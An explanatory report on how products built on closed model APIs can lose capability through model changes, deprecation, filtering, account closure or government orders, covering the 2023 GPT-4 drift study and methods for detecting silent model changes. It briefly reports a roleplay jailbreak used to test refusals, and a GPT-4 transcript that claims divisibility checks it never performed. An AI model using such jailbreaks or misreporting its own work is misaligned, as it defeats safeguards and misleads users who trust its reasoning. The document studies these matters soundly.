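# Revocability of Capability Built on Closed Model APIs

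## What a product built on a closed model API depends on

A closed model API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests to an AI model that stays on its provider's machines. The provider keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and returns only the model's answers. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both sell this access by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Some customers use it to build chat products or research pipelines. Many now build agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files.

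Building on a closed model API is cheap to start, because the customer needs no special hardware or machine-learning staff. But the customer depends on continued access to a model they don't hold. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without permission, while an API customer has only an account. The model's owner, or a government with power over the owner, can change, limit or switch off the model behind that account. How badly this would hurt a product depends on which of its parts the customer holds and which the provider holds, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

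### From the firm's program to the provider's door

A hypothetical six-person firm sells a coding agent. A user reports that a login page rejects every email address containing a plus sign, and asks the agent to fix it.

A request to the model starts in the firm's scaffold (engineers often say "harness"), which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into a product or agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer. The scaffold sends the model instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a text search for the code that checks email addresses. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the end of the conversation and sends the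 whole conversation again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds on a hard task. The firm's code does the searching, editing and testing, but each decision about what to search for and what to edit comes from the model on the provider's server.

A scaffold can be very small. *mini-swe-agent*, an open-source coding agent from a team at Princeton and Stanford, has about 100 lines of Python at its core, gives the model only the command line as a tool, and works with practically any model. Its packaged download is about 100 kilobytes. OpenAI's harness is also open source, so anyone may study it, build on it or fork it, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer's (2026) guide to a talk on Codex. Researchers can measure how much a scaffold adds to a bare model, but it does not include the model itself.

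The imaginary firm's folder holds the control loop, the prompts, the tool definitions, a settings file (with an address, a model name and a key), logs of past jobs, and perhaps a collection of old bugs for testing the agent. It doesn't hold the model's weights, and even the logs are incomplete. When a model reasons before it answers, Bolin explains, OpenAI's server returns a readable summary and an encrypted item, which the scaffold stores and sends back with the next request for the server to decrypt. When a conversation gets long, Codex calls an OpenAI service that replaces the history with a shorter list, including another encrypted item that carries over the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. If access stopped halfway through the login fix, the firm would have the edited files, a transcript, and a piece of the agent's memory that it could not read. A firm can also let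 OpenAI run the Codex harness, through a service that entered public beta in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

Every request carries a key, a secret string that ties it to the firm's account. The provider decides whether the key works, and OpenAI's *API Overview* states that revoking one takes a few seconds to take effect. A firm that loses its key is not permitted to use another company's, because OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to buy, sell or transfer keys.

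Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give the customer "permission to use the Services" but don't transfer any part of the model. They also make the customer the owner of the outputs, so as far as Anthropic is concerned, the corrected login code belongs to the firm.

The request goes to an endpoint, defined by an address and model name that the firm can edit in the settings file. Codex works with any endpoint that follows the same interface, so switching suppliers may take only one changed line, but the new model may not be able to do the job.

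A model name can refer to a snapshot, which the provider says it will not update, or an alias, which the provider may point to newer versions over time. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" follows the current ChatGPT model. OpenAI moved it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, each time recommending other models for production use. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview*. A name without a date can be either an alias or a snapshot. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* addresses this confusion.

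### On the provider's side

On many recent models, requests must pass safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. The provider trains and tunes the classifiers, and the customer sees only their decision. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns the same success code as a normal answer, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. If the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, the content is empty. The response usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", but the category can be blank. Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger the cyber category, which could affect a firm that repairs login pages.

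The firm can arrange a fallback, which sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's help pages, fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers must set it up. The firm can name up to three substitutes or let Anthropic choose, and the response shows which model answered. Anthropic does not list the default substitute for each model, so a firm that lets Anthropic choose finds out which model it got only after the request is answered. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour.

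OpenAI's safety checks on biology and cybersecurity requests can delay a response and then withhold it, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also monitors agents at work for signs of misalignment, roughly conduct that departs from what people intended, and can stop a conversation for review. The customer can retrieve an alert about such an event. OpenAI gives the reason as a "customer-safe description", but gives no reason to customers whose requests it does not store. Since June 2026 OpenAI has also offered a dashboard of blocked requests, which sorts them by end user if the customer labels its users.

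The server then assembles the prompt, and the firm never handles the finished version. OpenAI's interface gives the most weight to system messages, followed by the developer's messages, the user's, and the model's own earlier replies. The firm supplies its instructions and tool list, but Bolin writes that the server fixes the order of the opening items and controls the content of the system message, which outranks everything the firm sends.

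Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. This promise does not cover the systems around the weights, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next token). If a stable model starts to behave oddly, Anthropic considers an update to those systems the most likely cause. Fixed weights determine much of a model's capability (what it can do under some prompt), but the product's users experience its behaviour (what it does under the prompt given). Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, describes a clear case of this difference from June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two products on one underlying model, with different safeguards and different rules about who may have access.

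The firm can roughly check the promise by running its old bugs through the agent again and counting the fixes. OpenAI recommends this kind of testing, along with pinned versions. The test is imprecise because outputs vary from run to run even when the model has not changed. Log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token, would allow a more precise check, but GPT-6 Astra does not provide them. Behaviour does change under a fixed model name. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI announced a fix for a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days before, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. In this case, OpenAI disclosed a change that would matter to a firm whose agent reads screenshots.

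The lowest layer is the chips, in data centres that the provider owns or rents. The firm sees them only indirectly, through processing times and overload errors. The provider also depends on other companies at this layer. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if one of its vendors cuts off a service that Anthropic needs to supply that customer.

### Resellers, open weights and distillation

The firm might buy from a cloud company instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells many developers' models through its Bedrock service. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that its closed models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were available there. AWS also offers a separate Claude Platform on AWS, which has the same models under the same names as Anthropic's own API, according to AWS's *Available models*.

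A firm that buys model access from a reseller is still largely subject to the developer's terms, even though the reseller handles the data. AWS's *Data retention* gives the example of Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Bedrock does not share the customer's prompts with Anthropic, but Anthropic grants access only if the customer lets AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have people review them. If a customer insists on zero retention, the model shows up as "unavailable" and requests to it fail. Exemptions go through Anthropic. Either the reseller or the developer can therefore cut the firm off.

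The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off access in this way, because anyone can download the weights. It may later take the files down, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. (The argument that API access keeps dangerous capability contained relies on the same fact.) If an open model is good enough at fixing login pages, the firm could run it on its own or rented machines, and nobody could alter it without the firm's knowledge.

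Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. OpenAI describes one of its small voice models as distilled. The firm owns thousands of outputs from its agent's past jobs, but the contract bars it from using them to train a replacement that would make it independent. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to train competing models, and one of its classifier categories covers requests that could help to build them. OpenAI allows customers to train models that sort or classify data if they keep those models to themselves. It also lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's models by training them further on their own examples, but the fine-tuned model stays with OpenAI.

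### How a capability can go

Revocation here means any act by a provider or government that removes or reduces a capability a customer had through an API. It can happen in five ways.

A change to the model is the hardest to notice because the API returns no error. It keeps answering under the same model name, but with different weights, or with the same weights behind a new router or filter. Drift is the usual word for a change over time in how the model behind one name responds to the same requests. The firm finds out, if at all, when the agent starts to fail on bugs it used to fix.

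When a provider retires a model, it first announces the deprecation and later shuts the model down, after which requests to it fail. On its deprecations page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. It reserves the right to give less notice if there are safety or compliance concerns. Shutting down a base model also shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions of it.

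When a provider filters some requests, a product loses only part of its capability. The agent might still fix login pages but stop at anything that resembles an attack on one.

When a provider closes a customer's account, that customer loses access to all of the provider's models. Anthropic may end a contract for its own convenience with 30 days' notice. It may suspend access much faster, for instance if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of the customer's users has broken its policies, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It must then make "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. If an organisation does not send OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, suspicious cybersecurity activity by one user can lead OpenAI to temporarily revoke the whole organisation's access to certain models.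 If the organisation does send identifiers, OpenAI can block only the user responsible, but the block may last because OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

A government can cut off a customer's access by ordering the provider to end it. The order may cover one customer, one country or everyone. Anthropic's terms let the company terminate service immediately upon notice if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. The customer may have done nothing wrong and may have no standing in the dispute.

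These ways run into one another, since a filter that fires often enough can end in a closed account. Five questions make one revocation comparable with the next:

1. Who acted? It may be the provider, the provider's own supplier, a reseller or a government, and the party that sends the bad news is not always the one that made the decision.
2. With what notice? The range runs from six months to the few seconds a key takes to die.
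3. Could the customer see it? A failed request is plain to any program. A refusal with a success code is visible to a program that looks for it, and a changed model may be visible only to someone who kept old test results.
4. What was lost? The firm might lose the whole model, one kind of request or some of the quality, and the loss weighs less if another endpoint can do the same work.
5. Was it reversed? The provider still has the weights, so it can usually restore what it took away. The service may return with stricter filters, however, and by then the user with the plus sign in their email address may have found another coding agent.

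## How GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023

Running the old version of a model beside the new one can show that the model behind a name has changed. In mid-2023 OpenAI's customers could do this with its two main models, GPT-4 (then its strongest) and GPT-3.5 (the cheaper one). OpenAI had released a first snapshot of each in March. On June 13 it released new snapshots and announced that the aliases "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo" would switch to them on June 27 (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). Customers who wanted to stay on the March versions had to request them by their dated names.

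Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, put more than 11,000 questions to the March and June versions of each model. The paper's first version, released in July 2023, covered four tasks and prompted headlines about ChatGPT getting dumber. A revision completed by the end of October extended it to eight tasks. The figures below come from the revision unless the text names the first version. A workshop paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, covers only the mathematics and code. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in 2024 (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*).

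### Eight tasks, two models

The researchers sent each question as a plain user message and left the system message at its default. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to a low 0.1. Each task had one main score.

| Task | Questions | What counts | GPT-4 March | GPT-4 June | GPT-3.5 March | GPT-3.5 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | 1,000 | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
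| Counting "happy" numbers | 500 | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Direct answer | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Multi-step fact questions, through an agent | 7,405 | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| Writing code | 50 | Runs and passes as sent | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
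| US medical licensing exam | 340 | Correct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact match | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

The two models often moved in opposite directions, and each improved on some tasks and declined on others. Chance could explain much of the smaller differences, such as GPT-4's dip on the medical exam, but other differences are far too large for that. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every survey question both times, but 27% of its answers changed between the March and June snapshots. Running the March snapshot twice changed only 2.8% of answers, and running the June snapshot twice changed 7.0%.

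The sensitive questions were requests that a model is not supposed to answer directly, such as one for ways to make money while breaking the law. The researchers labelled all the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered fewer of them in June and explained its refusals less, so that its average response shrank from 652 characters to 141. They then wrapped each request in a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, which asks the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the requests in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 went only from 100% to 96%. OpenAI would presumably count GPT-4's change as progress. (These refusals came as ordinary sentences in the answer, without the separate refusal signal that a safety classifier on a 2026 model sends.)

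Chen and colleagues suspected that many of GPT-4's results had changed because it had become worse at following instructions. They tested this with simple instructions, such as to give the answer in square brackets or not to apologise. GPT-4 usually followed them in March but mostly failed to in June, while GPT-3.5 changed little. GPT-4's success rate moved by no more than four percentage points when it had a single edit to make (adding a comma to each word, removing quotation marks or capitalising every letter), but it fell by 24 points when GPT-4 had to add commas and remove quotation marks together. In one example, the June version was told to capitalise a passage and add a comma to each word, and it put a comma after every letter.

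### The prime-number test

The result that drew the most attention came from questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?", each with an instruction to reason in steps before answering yes or no in square brackets. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it usually helped models of that period reason better. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out four steps and correctly answered yes, while the June version wrote only "[No]". Over the whole test, GPT-4's average answer fell from 638 characters to 3.9, about the length of "[No]".

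In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June. This drop alone doesn't show that GPT-4 lost a skill, because a program that always prints "prime" would score 100% on this test and one that always prints "composite" would score 0%, though neither can tell whether a number is prime. The revised version added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, which the researchers drew at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. The table below gives the study's percentages as counts, alongside the results of three mechanical rules.

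| Who or what answers | Right on 500 primes | Right on 500 composites | Score on primes only | Score on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: always "prime" | 500 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Rule: always "composite" | 0 | 500 | 0% | 50% |
| Rule: "composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | 500 | about 337 | 100% | about 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 488 | 352 | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 12 | 499 | 2.4% | 51.1% |

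A switch from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" would reproduce the result in the paper's first version almost exactly, while the score on the full set would stay at 50%. The June version of GPT-4 did call 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite. But the March version correctly identified 352 of the composites, so such a switch doesn't explain the whole fall from 84% to 51%.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had noticed in July that the original test included no composite numbers, and had run their own test. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they used 500 composites, each the product of two primes, with no prime factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions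 were equally bad at the task.

The choice of composites probably explains why the two teams disagree about the March version. About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, so most randomly drawn composites are easy to identify. The last-digit rule in the table would score about 84% on Chen and colleagues' set but miss every composite in Narayanan and Kapoor's.

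The transcripts also support this. In March GPT-4 correctly rejected 16450 as prime because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5. But it wrote that dividing 4323 by 3 gives "1441 with a remainder", when 3 times 1441 is exactly 4323. It made the same mistake with 11, which also divides 4323. For 19997 it listed the primes to check, up to 139, and then said, without doing any division, that none of them divides the number. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as pretending to run the test. Chen and colleagues inspected eight transcripts, judged the logic mostly sound, and found the conclusion correct in seven.

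This does not prove that GPT-4 was going by the last digit, but it shows that a score of 84% required little arithmetic. The instruction to think step by step still helped the March version, raising its score from 59.6% to 84%. It made almost no difference to the June version, which scored 51.0% without it and 51.1% with it.

In March, GPT-3.5 tended to print "[No]" before working through the steps. The steps sometimes led it to the correct conclusion that the number was prime, but the scoring counted the initial "[No]". By June it usually put the steps first and the answer last, which accounts for at least part of its improvement.

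The decline on the other mathematics test, which Chen and colleagues added in the revision, is harder to dismiss. Each question asked how many happy numbers lie in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. When told to think step by step in March, GPT-4 wrote about 2,160 characters of working on average and got 83.6% right. Always giving the best fixed answer, "1", would have been right only about a third of the time. In June, given the same instruction, GPT-4 averaged ten characters, mostly answered "1", and scored 35.2%. Without the instruction, it scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The June version had stopped working the answer out when told to, but it was no worse at answering directly.

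### Working programs that failed the test

For the code task, the researchers used the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each prompt contained the problem, a Python template and an instruction to generate only the code. The researchers submitted each answer, unedited, to the website's automatic judge.

The June version of GPT-4 put three backticks and the word "python" on a line before its program, and three more backticks after it. These marks make the program appear in a box in a chat window, but they are a syntax error in Python, so the program fails before any of it runs. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the first version of the study did not check whether the code was otherwise correct, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported a similar complaint from the software developer Simon Willison. In the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra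 text and submitted the programs again.

| GPT-4 version | Accepted as sent | Accepted after removing non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| March | 26 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| June | 5 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The June version of GPT-4 probably wrote better programs but did not follow an instruction about how to deliver them. Luck could explain some of its nine extra passes in a sample of 50. GPT-3.5 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its accepted programs fell from 11 to one, but after the clean-up the June version did slightly better than the March version.

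### Had GPT-4 lost a capability?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was that the study had measured behaviour, and that readers had taken it for capability. A model that has a capability may or may not show it in response to a particular prompt. They explained the difference by describing how developers trained chatbots at the time. Pre-training, the long first stage on huge amounts of text, gives a model its capabilities, and it costs so much that developers don't repeat it for an existing model. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model responds, and can bring out a capability or suppress one. It is cheap, and developers do it regularly. Capabilities should therefore stay much the same between updates while behaviour changes a lot, and they found nothing in the first version of the study that contradicted this.

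Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) were right that the capability survived on code, since removing a few characters revealed a model at least as good as before. On the hard composites there was little capability to lose. Whether the model lost capability on happy numbers is unresolved. Narayanan and Kapoor told an audience in October 2023 that slightly different prompts would bring the capability out, but for happy numbers Chen and colleagues report only prompts with and without the standard step-by-step instruction. One successful prompt is enough to show that a capability survives, but it is very hard to prove from outside that a capability has gone, because a better prompt might exist however many have failed.

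*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead defines capability as a model's consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. It warns against reading much into a single failure, which may just be a problem in parsing the answer. By that definition, GPT-4 shows a weakness when it skips the working on 500 similar questions, at least for prompts of that kind. This definition is closer to what a customer cares about, because a customer's product uses particular prompts.

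The revision incorporated much of the criticism. Chen and colleagues cited Narayanan and Kapoor's article, acknowledged that June GPT-4 was strongly biased towards answering "composite", and reported that the code it generated had improved. They kept their broader conclusion that the behaviour of the "same" service can change substantially in a short time. Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the team had never accused OpenAI of deliberately making GPT-4 worse to save computing costs, a rumour circulating at the time. In the Scientific American article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very hard to tell whether either model was getting better or worse overall.

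OpenAI was already responding to complaints about quality before the study appeared. In early June, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick wrote that "the API does not just change without us telling you" (Willison, 2023). On July 13, OpenAI executive Peter Welinder denied that the company had made GPT-4 "dumber" and suggested that heavy users simply notice more faults, according to Digital Trends (2023), which dates the study to July 19. OpenAI declined to discuss the study with Scientific American. On July 20, it added a note to its June announcement conceding that, although most of its metrics had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It advised customers to pin a dated version and promised not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs. It also postponed shutting down the March versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from September 13, 2023, to June 13, 2024, at the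 earliest.

### What breaks in a product

Suppose the six-person firm with the coding agent had been operating in 2023, using the alias "gpt-4" and running whatever code it returned. If its jobs resembled the LeetCode problems, about half of the programs would have worked on June 26 and one in ten on June 28. The firm's users would have seen a broken product even though the new model was better at programming. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that behaviour drift and lost capability can have much the same effect on users, and that deployed code "might simply break" when the model underneath changes.

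The firm could fix the formatting with a few lines of code that strip out the marks, and it would then be better off than in March. If the model had lost a capability, the firm would have to look for another model. Either way, someone first has to work out what went wrong, and Chen and colleagues note that a formatting change is especially hard to detect when the code goes straight into a larger pipeline.

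The same update could also greatly improve a product. In the multi-step fact test, GPT-4 worked inside an agent from LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building on language models. Its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. Some of the March failures occurred because the toolkit could not parse GPT-4's output. GPT-3.5's score in the same agent fell from 22.8% to 14.0%. A firm using either model could not have predicted the effect on its own product from OpenAI's statement that most metrics had improved.

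To find out how a new version will affect its product before the alias moves to it, a builder has to rerun its own test cases on that version. Programmers call this regression testing. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied a toxicity detector built on a model API. They found that an update can lower the detector's performance and change which prompt design works best. They argue that ordinary software tests are poorly suited to models because outputs vary between runs, small changes of wording can alter the result, and correctness is less clear-cut than in other software.

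Two weeks is not long for all this. Pinning the March version bought more time, but OpenAI still planned to shut that version down.

### Two snapshots at two dates

The March and June versions had different dated names, and OpenAI had announced the June ones and promised to keep each version fixed. The study, despite its reputation, therefore did not catch OpenAI changing a model in secret. Testing OpenAI's promise would have required running the same version on widely separated dates and comparing the results, a method that later work on undisclosed changes extends.

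The study also didn't measure the ChatGPT app, where many people had formed their impression that GPT-4 was getting worse. Willison suspected that OpenAI updated the models in the app much more often than those in the API. Because the study compared only two versions of each model, its results can't show a trend or whether a later version reversed any of the changes.

The cause is also unknown. Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University suggested to Scientific American that efforts to make GPT-4 safer might also have made it less talkative about prime numbers. Kapoor thought OpenAI might have fine-tuned it on fewer primes and more composites, which would have shifted its default answer. OpenAI had not published enough about the update for outsiders to tell. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, but thought the missing release notes might be the most important issue, because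 developers could not build dependable software on a model that changed every few months without documentation.

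## Undisclosed changes behind an unchanged model name

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes, whereas the 2023 ChatGPT study compared versions that OpenAI had announced. They sent the same request to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. From over 1.7 million responses, they flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

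The changes are only suspected, because no provider confirmed one. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### One token an hour

Using test questions to monitor an endpoint for undisclosed changes is expensive. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues instead send only the letter "x" and ask for one token in response.

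Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones (5 to 20, depending on the provider). Fine-tuning a model or storing its weights less precisely usually alters all of its weights, so these numbers change even when the model still writes the same token.

Log probabilities also vary when the model has not changed. A server processes many customers' requests together, and both the mix of requests and the chip that handles them slightly affect the arithmetic. The researchers therefore compare averages. In this invented example, an endpoint returns log probabilities for two tokens, three times on Monday and three times on Tuesday.

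| Token | Monday | Monday average | Tuesday | Tuesday average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.78, −0.80, −0.82 | −0.80 | 0.30 |
| "The" | −1.65, −1.60, −1.55 | −1.60 | −1.05, −1.10, −1.15 | −1.10 | 0.50 |

The test statistic, S, is the average of the differences, ignoring their signs:

S = (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40

In ordinary probabilities, "X" has fallen from about 61% to 45% and "The" has risen from 20% to 33%. A customer who always takes the likeliest token would get "X" on both days and notice nothing. (If a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.)

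A permutation test checks whether the 0.40 could be due to chance. It divides the six responses into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways and recalculates S each time. Only the true split and its mirror image reach 0.40, and every other split gives less than 0.2. Chance would therefore produce a gap this large 10% of the time, which is too often to rule it out. With ten responses on each side there are 184,756 possible splits, so the same clean separation would be overwhelming evidence against chance.

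The sensitivity test used 58 altered copies of each of five small open-weight models. Some copies had been fine-tuned for one step on one example, and others had about one weight in a thousand removed. The tracker scored an altered copy higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A test based on 100 algebra questions reached 88%, and one comparing longer text answers reached 67%. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents with the tracker, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the text comparison.

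The live monitoring used a much less sensitive rule. Each hour it compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, and it reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token on the list has become about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the invented change above would not have counted. The count of 37 therefore leaves out many changes of the size that the method caught in the laboratory. It also does not measure quality, because a flagged change may have made the model better. In one case, at the host Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that turns text into tokens.

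### Why most of the changes were on open-weight models

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, largely because most of the endpoints the researchers could watch served such models. If every endpoint at Azure, xAI and OpenAI counts as closed, the study's figures for individual providers combine as follows.

| Provider | Endpoints | Observation time, all endpoints added up | Suspected changes |
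|---|---|---|---|
| Seven providers of open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 years | 34 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 years | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 years | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 years | 0 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, compared with about 27 if every endpoint had changed at the same rate. On average, each open-weight endpoint changed about once a year, and each closed one about once every four years. Most of that gap is due to OpenAI's endpoints, which had no recorded changes. Endpoints at Azure and xAI together averaged about 0.7 changes a year, but that rate is based on only three changes, too few to support a conclusion. The 34 open-weight changes are also not fully independent, because two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

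The method works only where an API returns log probabilities, which is a larger gap in the evidence. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. The study's sample had no endpoint from Anthropic or Google. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that Anthropic did not offer log probabilities as of March 2025, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra does not return them either. The evidence is therefore favorable for OpenAI's older models but does not show how often most of the strongest closed models change.

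Providers can also later make undisclosed changes harder to detect. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A provider that wanted to hide changes could recognise the test prompt "x" and answer it from a stored copy. Chauvin and colleagues think a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one caught making an unannounced update.

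The customers affected by those 34 changes could have run the same weights themselves or moved to another host. Many rent because it is cheaper or easier, and while they do, they depend on the host much as an API customer depends on OpenAI. But they can still check the host's answers against those of the original weights, while customers of a closed model can only compare its current answers with its past ones.

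### A test that needs only text

Three quarters of endpoints return no log probabilities, so several of the same researchers looked for a test that doesn't need them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability.

Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, makes such prompts useful. If the model's raw score for one token exceeds its score for the other by d, and only these two are in play, it picks the first with probability

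p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. At a tie, d is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the weights raises d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p becomes 50.25%, a shift that nobody could see without tens of thousands of requests. At a temperature of 0.001, p becomes 99.995%. The model used to give two answers and now gives one, which a handful of requests will show. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is well ahead, the low temperature has the opposite effect. The model gives the same answer before and after, and the change stays hidden. The paper proves the general version of this, for ties among any number of tokens and almost any small change to the weights.

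Exact ties should be very rare, but computers round their numbers, which creates more of them, and noise from shared servers makes near-ties behave like ties. To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then send five such prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers, and later send each three more times to see whether the mix has changed. On a set of altered models like the one above, this method did almost as well as log probabilities, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year.

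In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is more than two changes per endpoint per year, well above the rate in the earlier study, though the endpoints and the rule for flagging changes were different. Only one of the eight changes has a known cause. The host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter model on January 29, 2026, according to its public changelog. Two more changes, to a DeepSeek model on other hosts, may be similar swaps. The Mistral redirection was disclosed, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model without knowing that the new one was responding.

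The method needs to see a model's first token, but many closed models reason before they answer and hide the reasoning, so the customer never sees that token. The search failed for this reason on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints. The researchers also left out any endpoint that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens on average, which would exclude most leading models.

### Tests for a swapped model

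Some audits test whether a provider serves the model it advertises. A host has a motive to cheat because a smaller model costs less to run, and so does a quantised one, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested hosts of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, and found that a third of the endpoints deviated from the reference weights.

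Outsiders can detect a swap between quite different models. *KBF* (2026) audits resellers by asking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model makes its own repeatable mistakes. It caught all 155 substitutions tested, with no false alarms in 16 controls. But it uses the developer's official endpoint as the reference for checking resellers, so it cannot test the developer.

Quantisation is much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit version, and they were right about half the time, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Ordinary benchmarks barely helped detect it either. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Customers lose little on such tests, but a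 small average loss can hide a larger one on a particular task.

A provider can also send only some requests to a different model. When Cai and colleagues sent 20% of requests to an 8-bit substitute, a standard statistical test on the output text detected it about 5% of the time, which is the same as the test's false-alarm rate.

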